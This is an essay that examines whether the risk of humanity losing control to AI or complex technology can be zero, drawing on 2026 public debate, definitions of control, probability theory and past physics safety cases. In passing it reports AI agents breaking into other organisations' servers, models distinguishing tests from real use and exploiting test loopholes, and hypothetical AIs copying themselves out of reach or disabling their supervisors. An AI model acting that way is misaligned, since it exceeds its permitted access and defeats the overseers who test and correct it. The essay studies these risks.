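# Can the Risk of Humanity Losing Control Through Technological Complexity and AI Be Zero?

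## What it would mean for humanity to lose control of itself

Humanity loses control of itself when people, collectively and lastingly, lose the ability to choose and change the course of their civilisation. Most writers on the subject focus on artificial intelligence as the cause, though an unintelligent technology could also grow too complex for anyone to manage. The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In the Associated Press story *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) traces it to two mathematicians. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would seek their own objectives and people would be unable to stop them.

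Some people think there is at least some risk of humanity losing control of itself, while others think there is none. Anyone judging the claim that there is no risk first needs to know what people would lose.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument intensified in September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions themselves, such as running programs. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers played down the news by pointing out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

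On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down because a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that pacing development would be worth the drawbacks. Much of this alarm concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Veiga calls the term loosely defined, and people on both sides use it that way.

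When reporters asked US President Donald Trump about concerns that AI could cause human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Four days later, he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific in an interview covered in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. A few weeks earlier, Huang had advised AI labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Yann LeCun, formerly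 Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

These replies rule out less than they seem to. Huang's estimate of zero applies only to the world ending by 2030. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by the same date but adds that AI carries many real risks. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with the help of comparably powerful AIs. But he is worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Trump's denial is the broadest because it covers AI takeover as well as extinction. In the same run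 of posts, though, he wrote that AI does need one guardrail, a strong and smart president. If so, the danger still exists, and the guardrail may be lost when that president leaves office.

Extinction is also too narrow a measure of losing control. Extinction through technology would be one way for humanity to lose control, but people could also lose control and live on, perhaps in comfort. The probability of losing control through technology therefore cannot be lower than the probability of extinction through technology, and it could be a good deal higher. Proof that AI will never kill everyone would leave most of the wider question unanswered.

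On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Burnham also read out the conclusion of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent by the directors of the government's research body for advanced AI. The conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about this, but said more firmly that there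 is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham said it was not "all doom".

### What control is

Burnham's principle concerns control over AI systems. Whether people who kept that control would also keep control of their own future depends on what control is, and few writers on the subject define it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises this omission and offers a definition. Somebody is in control if they can set goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals are within plausible reach and would not have come about anyway. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. The first condition means that failing to prevent tomorrow's sunrise doesn't count as losing control, and the second means that wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as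 having it.

This differs from the engineering notion of control, in which a controller acts on a device. Chin and colleagues want a term that also applies to a schoolteacher or a governing party, neither of which operates a device. They also want to shift attention from commanding other things to achieving one's goals. Their example is a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

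The same farmer can illustrate the four conditions they think anyone must meet to be in control. Suppose the farmer wants to feed a family through the winter.

The first condition is the ability to set goals and change them. The farmer decides to grow wheat, and when the wheat fails in June, switches to turnips. A farmer who could only keep sowing wheat would have lost some control, even if nobody else had gained it. Goals form a hierarchy. Growing wheat serves the higher goal of feeding the family, and giving up wheat may be the way to achieve that goal.

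Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The farmer checks the soil gauge, concludes that the field is too dry, and opens the sluice. Each step can fail separately. The gauge reading may be wrong or late, the farmer may hesitate, or the water may arrive after the plants have died.

The loop also needs enough capacity to respond to whatever disturbs it, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. A farmer who can manage a dry week with one pump will need more in a drought. The farmer must also be able to respond often enough, and even ten pumps won't be sufficient if he can visit the field only once a month.

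Finally, the sub-goals have to fit together. A hired hand paid by the acre will plough fast and shallow, so the hand's goal conflicts with the farmer's. Two hands may also get in each other's way, for example by drawing on the same well. Chin and colleagues call the fit between a hand's goal and the farmer's vertical alignment, and the fit between the hands' goals horizontal alignment.

Humanity is a harder case than a farm because it has no single mind. Under the definition, though, the party that sets the goals may be a collective whose members have goals of their own. To the extent that humanity sets goals, it does so through elections, treaties, markets and habit, and Burnham's compact is an attempt to do so. Humanity would lose this ability if people died out, or if they survived but could no longer choose anything together or leave a course they had once taken.

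In humanity's control loop, laboratories, statistical offices and newspapers do the sensing, parliaments and boardrooms decide, and officials and engineers act. AI has already begun to interfere with the sensing. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could then go unnoticed until after release.

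A civilisation's capacity to control itself depends largely on how fast it can respond. Burnham told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If attacks become frequent enough, even the best defenders will fall behind if they handle each one by hand.

Parts of humanity often work against each other. Trump said he worried that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Every company and country might run its own affairs competently while together they fail to get something that nearly all of them want.

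If an entity needs all four conditions to have control, it loses control when it loses any one of them. The claim of zero risk is therefore demanding, because the risk of losing each condition must be zero.

### Losing control of AI and losing control of the future

Most of the literature defines something narrower, the loss of control over AI. For Bengio and colleagues, this means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say the risk depends on capability, propensity and the deployment environment. Capability is what a system is able to do, such as evade oversight. Propensity is what it tends to do, which includes misalignment, the pursuit of aims that conflict with those its developers, users or society intend. The deployment environment is the access, tools and supervision that people give the system. A highly capable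 system with harmful tendencies may achieve very little on an isolated computer, and a harmless one may have full access to a power grid for years without incident.

According to Veiga, they conclude that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. They call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous" and find that experts disagree widely about it. Their assessment dates from February 2026, before the July break-ins, so "current systems" refers to an earlier generation.

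Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed other definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only one that is capable enough. Some require that there be no clear way to regain control, but the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a very broad definition, which includes an AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The July incidents probably meet that definition, in which case loss of control has already happened and the risk is not zero. Anyone who claims the risk is zero must therefore mean a more serious loss of control.

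Losing control over humanity's future is more serious than losing control over AI, and either can happen without the other. Suppose an agent copies itself onto thousands of computers and nobody can find all the copies. The agent is outside anyone's control, and tracking down the last copy might cost more than any government would pay. But if the copies do little except use electricity, people will go on electing governments and changing their minds as before.

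Suppose instead that every AI system obeys its owner perfectly, and one small group uses the best systems to watch and overrule everybody else permanently. People collectively would have lost their say even though no AI had escaped. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody, so the same situation can leave one group in control and another without it. They also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what people depend on. If interacting automated systems wrecked the food supply, people would go hungry whether or not anything was in charge.

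Burnham's principle would not be enough even if every country kept to it, and it may not be strictly necessary. Chin and colleagues discuss Nyholm's 2022 work, which questions whether control over another being is always good, and their own framework does not require people to control AI systems directly. In principle, people could live alongside machines they do not command and still get what they care about. But that would take a great deal of trust in the machines' goals, and the example of the hired hand shows how badly this can go even when goals differ only slightly.

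### Temporary and permanent loss

People lose control of things all the time and get it back. Stix and colleagues sort the possibilities by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these two axes, with economic impact as a stand-in for both, and arrived at three degrees:

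- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Their example is human extinction.

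Stix and colleagues do not claim that the boundaries are exact, and the axes of their graph use an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. The scheme still helps separate the July incidents, which look like deviations, from the outcomes people fear. But they left out human disempowerment, the outcome that matters most here, because of its uncertain nature, so a future in which everyone is alive and fed but permanently without influence has no obvious place among the three degrees. That future would clearly be a loss of control by humanity. It would be as permanent as extinction, though perhaps with no deaths or financial losses.

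A loss of control becomes permanent when it disables the means of recovery. A country that loses its electricity for a week still has engineers, spare parts and a government that wants to restore power. Without the engineers and parts, the outage would last years. If nobody wanted to restore power, or nobody who wanted to could act, it might never end. A long record of recovering from temporary losses is therefore only limited evidence about whether people could recover from a loss that left them unable to make repairs.

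### Active and passive loss

Humanity can also lose control either actively or passively. In an active loss, AI systems resist by hiding what they are doing, copying themselves out of reach, or disabling the people and programs that supervise them. A passive loss happens without such resistance, as people hand over decisions because AI systems make them faster or more cheaply, or because a competitor has already handed them over. After a while, nobody is left who could take the decisions back. Researchers call one version of this gradual disempowerment.

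Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describes three mechanisms by which AI could disempower people. Domination, where AI systems exercise power over humans, is an active loss of control. Disenfranchisement, where AI systems come to play the main role in determining humanity's future, could happen with everybody's consent. Incapacitation, where AI systems undermine people's power to get desirable things, could be active or passive.

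The distinction matters for the claim of zero risk because the popular reassurances mostly address active loss. Franzen's point about fighting back, for example, assumes there is an enemy. Another such reassurance is that an AI would not want to rule, which may well be true but doesn't help if people insist on putting it in charge.

An AI system can also do damage without an active or a passive loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, in which a system fails without having a wrong aim. They argue that such malfunctions might still occasionally occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because they are difficult to rule out in advance. A system that malfunctions in this way stops doing what people rely on it to do, but it neither resists them nor takes over their decisions with their agreement.

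### The objection that humanity never had control

One argument for zero risk is that humanity has never been in control of itself, so it has no control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for a version of this argument about AI. The argument has some force when applied to humanity as a whole. Nobody decided whether the industrial revolution would happen, which languages people would speak, or how large the world's population would be, and wars have begun that hardly anyone wanted.

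But control comes in degrees and at different levels, so people can have little of it at one level and a fair amount at another. A farmer who has no say over the weather can still choose what to plant. Humanity has sometimes met all four conditions at once. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had measured the damage, diplomats set a goal and later tightened it, and manufacturers who might have held out switched to substitutes. The ozone layer has begun to recover. Humanity could lose the ability to act this way, whether or not we call that ability control.

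The objection is partly right. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time and does not require superintelligence. But this conclusion is little help in reassuring the public. If humanity already has only slight control, what remains is more valuable and probably easier to destroy. And anyone who says the risk is zero because humanity never had any control to lose has conceded what the people asking about the risk feared.

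## What counts as zero risk and what counts as nonzero

A person can accept that humanity has some control to lose and still say that the risk of losing it is zero. "Zero" has at least four meanings in that claim, and an argument that the risk is zero in one sense may not support the claim that it is zero in another.

An event may be logically impossible, like meeting a married bachelor. The description contradicts itself, so we can rule it out without looking at the world. An event may instead be physically impossible, like an engine running forever without fuel. This involves no contradiction, but it would violate the laws of nature. "Zero" may also be a probability that somebody assigns in a mathematical model or as a measure of their own belief. Or the event may be possible but too improbable to act on. It is physically possible for all the air in a small room to move by chance into one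 half, but the probability is a decimal point followed by about 180 septillion zeros before the first other digit, so nobody prepares for it.

### What public denials mean

Humanity losing control is logically possible, since describing it involves no contradiction. The claim worth testing is that the risk is strictly zero, meaning that no route can lead to loss of control under any conditions that could arise. A route is a causal path to that outcome, such as an AI takeover, a gradual handover of decisions or a failure of complex systems. A negligible risk is above zero but below a stated threshold, so people ignore it in practice.

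Most public denials are claims that the risk is negligible, or claims about something narrower. In the interview where Jensen Huang gave his "0% chance" for 2030, he also called AI safety concerns legitimate and wanted AI companies to put engineers to work on safety and verification (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Yann LeCun's "zero concerns" describes how worried he is. He says any guess at the odds is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). In 2024 he put the figure below 0.01%. The software engineer Grady Booch compared his estimate to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to a corner and suffocate him. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", but he presumes they will eventually be superintelligent.

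A few people do seem to mean literally zero. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the risk at 0% in 2024, and Trump's word "hoax" seems to rule out even a small chance.

People can honestly say "zero" when they mean "too low to bother with", but calling a risk negligible requires a threshold, and they seldom give one. Astronomers set theirs by comparing the hazard from a particular asteroid with the background hazard from all objects of its size or larger. They consider consequences unlikely if the asteroid's hazard is below a hundredth of the background, and they keep monitoring it if the hazard is between a hundredth and the full background.

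Claims that the risk is nonzero can be just as vague. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero". That would be true whether the chance were 40% or one in a trillion.

Treating every probability below some threshold as zero is also a problem. Bernoulli, Buffon and others held that people could treat a high enough probability as "moral certainty". *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* recounts that the textbook writer Czuber declared them all wrong, because even the least probable event can still happen. *Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity and Related Kolmogorov's Ideas about The Physical Impossibility* illustrates the difficulty with coin tosses. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. Every other sequence of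 100 tosses has the same probability, so anyone who rules out 100 heads as too improbable must also rule out all the others, even though 100 tosses always produce one of these sequences.

Detailed stories about how AI might take control are a little like those coin sequences. Each may be too improbable to take seriously while their combined probability is considerable. Marcus complains that he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligence would get from motive to annihilating the species. His complaint is a reason to doubt each story, but a weaker reason to doubt that something of the kind will happen. The comparison is imperfect because one of the coin sequences has to come up, while nobody knows whether any takeover has to happen.

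### Cromwell's rule

Giving something a probability of exactly zero has an odd consequence. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H once somebody has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the person gave H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall. If the prior is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, so the result is zero however strong the evidence is.

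Suppose two people disagree about whether AI could ever take control from humanity. One puts the probability at one in a million, and the other puts it at zero. Then they see an event that is a thousand times more likely if AI can take control than if it cannot. The first person's probability rises to about 0.1%. A second, independent event of the same strength would raise it to about 50%, and a third to 99.9%. The other person's probability would still be zero.

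The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against prior probabilities of 0 or 1, except for statements that are logically true or false. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese one chance in a million, because with a prior of 0, astronauts returning with the cheese could not change his mind. The rule also applies to claims that seem physically impossible, since people can be wrong about the laws of nature.

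Cromwell's rule concerns beliefs, so it doesn't prove that AI could take control, any more than it proves that the moon could be made of cheese. It therefore isn't enough to argue that there is a risk because no probability is ever zero. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021), a paper on the foundations of probability, relies on a nonzero prior but doesn't claim that rationality requires one. Its reason is that Bayesian methods can compare how well evidence confirms two hypotheses only if both start above zero. The rule is most useful for asking people who say the risk is zero what could change their minds. If nothing could, their zero doesn't rest on evidence.

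Some philosophers object that a possible event can have probability zero. If a fair coin is tossed forever, any particular sequence of n tosses has probability (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the standard theory, each infinite sequence therefore has a probability of exactly zero, yet one of them has to come up. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) avoids this result by using infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. This gives each sequence a positive probability and so preserves what philosophers call regularity, the principle that every possible outcome has a positive probability.

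*History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) describes how Williamson argued against this solution in 2007. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. An endless run of heads starting at the second toss is the same kind of physical event, so its probability should also be p. But for every toss to land heads, the first must too, which halves the chance. So p = p/2, which means p must be zero. Defenders of infinitesimals reply that Williamson gets his equality by relabelling the tosses, which their theory doesn't permit.

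Whichever side is right, the debate does little to support the claim of zero risk. If Williamson is right, events with probability zero can happen, so even a sound model that gave loss of control a probability of zero would not establish strict zero. The examples also depend on picking out one exact outcome among infinitely many, whereas loss of control is a broad event that many different histories could bring about. It is more like getting at least 60 heads in the first 100 tosses than one particular infinite sequence.

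### One open route or every route closed

Finding one way humanity could lose control is enough to show that the risk is above zero. Showing that it is strictly zero requires ruling out every possible way, including those nobody has thought of, or finding a single safeguard that is certain to prevent them all. This difference follows from what the two claims mean, so it would remain even if the optimists were much better informed than the pessimists.

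There are many ways humanity might lose control that nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible. A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound, but as far as the people driving across it can tell, they are taking a risk. Someone who says the risk of losing control is zero must have checked these possibilities and ruled them out.

A single barrier looks like the easier way to reach zero risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four candidates. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false, and the four candidates are the main ways they see for that to happen. The science may be too difficult (a technical plateau). Humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI systems may have goals that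 keep them from destroying humanity (alignment). Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goal is to destroy it (oversight).

Humanity survives if any one of these stories is true. Cappelen and colleagues like this framing because it puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive instead of only finding fault with stories about its destruction. It also lets them estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on through all four. The table shows their results for five imaginary people. The middle columns give each person's confidence in a story, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

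| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, when it is about three times higher. They think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident, given the difficulties each story faces, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. To keep the total risk to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also be at least 75% confident that alignment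 or oversight will work.

Claiming strict zero requires complete certainty in at least one story, because the chance of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failing, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Being 99.9% sure of each story leaves a one-in-a-trillion chance of destruction. Most people would call that negligible, but the figure assumes that later stories stay reliable after earlier ones fail. If the strong optimist still gives the first story a 10% chance of failing, but whatever defeats it leaves each of the others only 50% reliable, the chance of destruction rises from 0.01% to 1.25%.

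Even complete certainty about one story might not make the risk of losing control zero, because Cappelen and colleagues define survival broadly. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of personal autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Humanity could well have lost the ability to choose its own course in such a world. A technical plateau also wouldn't prevent an unintelligent technology from growing too complex to manage.

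### How small doubts add up

If no single barrier blocks every route to losing control, people have to close each route separately. If there are five independent routes and an analyst is 99% confident that each is closed, the chance that all five are closed is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The chance that at least one is open is therefore about 4.9%.

The chance of an open route doesn't depend much on whether the five judgements are independent. It is 1% if they are all right or all wrong together, and at most 5% however they are related. To bring it down to one in a million, the analyst would need to be about 99.99998% confident that each route is closed. Few arguments justify that much confidence, if only because the argument itself may be mistaken.

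A 5% chance that a route is open implies a smaller risk of losing control, because events may never follow that route. If an open route had a one-in-ten chance of leading to loss of control, the overall risk would be about 0.5%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be about 0.005%. The analyst therefore needs to estimate both how likely each route is to be open and how likely events are to follow it if it is.

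The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of losing control is 0.01% a year, the chance of getting through a century without losing it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The risk is therefore about 1% over a century and about 9.5% over a thousand years. The yearly risks add up like this because the loss is lasting. Over the roughly four years Huang was talking about, the same yearly risk comes to just 0.04%, which rounds to 0%. He could therefore be right about 2030, for practical purposes, even if the risk over the century is large enough to worry about.

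The calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, which is a big assumption. If people learned from experience and halved the risk every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 0.15%. If the yearly risk grew as AI became more capable, the total would be higher than this calculation gives.

### "It has never happened"

One quick argument for zero risk is that technology has never destroyed humanity or permanently taken away its control. The blogger Scott Alexander considers the extinction version in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the base rate (how often something has happened in comparable cases) is 0%.

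Alexander responds with a different set of cases. He says that about a dozen times, a species in the human lineage has given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which makes the base rate 100%. He uses this example to argue that people who rely on a base rate should explain why they chose that one, which is as hard as thinking about the question in any other way. He isn't asking anyone to believe the 100% figure, and the biology behind it is debatable.

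Even if inventions are the right comparison, their record doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each invention had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 37% chance of a hundred in a row being safe. Under the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, something that has happened s times in n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening next time. For no catastrophes in a hundred inventions, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. The rule assumes that the event is possible, so it can't rule out a risk of exactly zero. But an estimate based on the record alone will be closer to 1% than to 0%.

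A safe record is also weaker evidence when conditions keep changing. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. If the patient then wants a larger dose, the doctor may look foolish repeating the warning, but nobody has tested that dose. AI systems become more capable every year, so the people who build them are in roughly the patient's position.

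*Rock is Strong*, a response to another of Alexander's essays, describes a security guard at a pillow shop who occasionally hears a noise that always turns out to be the wind. If he stops checking, he will almost certainly be right each night, perhaps for his entire career, but he will be useless if a burglar ever comes.

### "Nobody has proved there is a risk"

Other people treat the risk as zero until someone shows that the danger is real. Alexander treats this as one possible reading of what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea how things will go, it'll be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that society should go ahead with it.

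Cowen also argued, more convincingly, that stories of destruction are easier to tell because it is easier to destroy than to create, and that people who keep telling them talk themselves into pessimism. That is a good reason to distrust a vivid scenario, but not a reason to believe that the risk is zero. Cowen himself called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future that people might imagine.

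To test this kind of reasoning, Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows what the ship will do, but it would be strange to conclude that it can't hurt anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, wouldn't justify giving "kill all humans" a 1 percent chance, because the items need not be equally likely and anyone could make the danger look smaller by adding more.

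A lack of evidence counts against a danger if somebody has looked for it properly. Suppose a test would reveal a danger nine times out of ten if the danger existed, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then divides the odds of the danger by ten. If nobody has run the test, the odds don't change. Alexander recalls doctors announcing that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans when nobody had studied the question. AI safety tests fall between these two cases. People run them, but a clean result is weaker evidence now that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

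The same standard applies to people who expect the worst. Alexander proposes that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If the question is whether humanity will lose control, total uncertainty gives 50%. If the possible answers are that humanity keeps control, loses it to AI or loses it in some other way, the same uncertainty seems to give each a third, which makes the chance of losing control two thirds. So knowing nothing about a risk doesn't justify putting it at 50%, or at zero. Alexander doesn't use this rule for his own estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, a question he says he has thought about a lot.

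## How scientists have ruled out catastrophes before

Physicists have at least twice had to argue that a new technology could not destroy the world. In the 1940s, people feared that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and half a century later that a particle collider would create something that consumed the Earth. The physicists came about as close as anyone has to proving that the risk of a catastrophe is zero, but they had advantages that someone making the same claim about AI lacks.

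### Igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the first fear to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would release energy, which would heat more air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not strictly call it impossible when they set off the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Enrico Fermi offered a bet on it to relieve the tension.

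The full argument came a year after the test, in a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, because the reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart and heat the nuclei around them. Those nuclei pass some of the heat to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so this energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

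Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the fire goes out. Since they didn't know the true fusion rate, they exaggerated it, assuming that nuclei fuse nearly every time they collide hard enough and that each fusion releases as much energy as possible. Even then, the loss was greater than the gain at every temperature. The safety factor fell to about 1.6, uncomfortably close to 1, but only at more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

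Real bombs came nowhere near this. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees. He calculated that at 20 million degrees, even the most probable reactions would produce at least 10²⁶ times too little heat to replace what was lost, and that the shortfall would be much greater at a million degrees. He also noted that the centres of stars are at about 20 million degrees and contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water, yet those elements burn over millions or billions of years instead of exploding. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence because, he admitted, astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars were themselves partly theoretical.

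Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their secret report less confidently than they began it, writing that there remained a "distant possibility" of some less simple kind of burning that they had not analysed. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rates with a purpose-built accelerator and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the three had assumed.

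The physicists had shown that, if their understanding of the physics was right, a bomb could not create the conditions for a runaway fire, but their work did not give a probability of disaster. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

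### Colliders and dense stars

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it would produce a strangelet. This hypothetical clump of matter might convert every nucleus it touched into the same kind of matter until it had consumed the Earth. The usual reply is that similar collisions happen all the time. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

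Two groups of physicists used this kind of evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues put it below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, and Busza and colleagues gave limits as high as 1 in 100,000 on their most cautious assumptions. Both groups at first presented such limits as reassuring. Kent objected that, with six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. Dar and colleagues had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried the maximum risk their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63%.

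This figure was an upper limit, and Kent did not claim that the true risk was anywhere near it. The risk could be far lower or zero. He complained that nobody had asked beforehand how small a risk of destroying the world would have to be to be acceptable. He calculated that a limit consistent with the usual policy on radiation hazards would be about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were ignored. Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits and relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent thought that this argument might be defensible but that the public had heard a different one.

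The cosmic-ray argument also overlooked that people could not have observed the destruction of their own planet, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that RHIC had been running on this flawed safety case for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem and corrected for it. The corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

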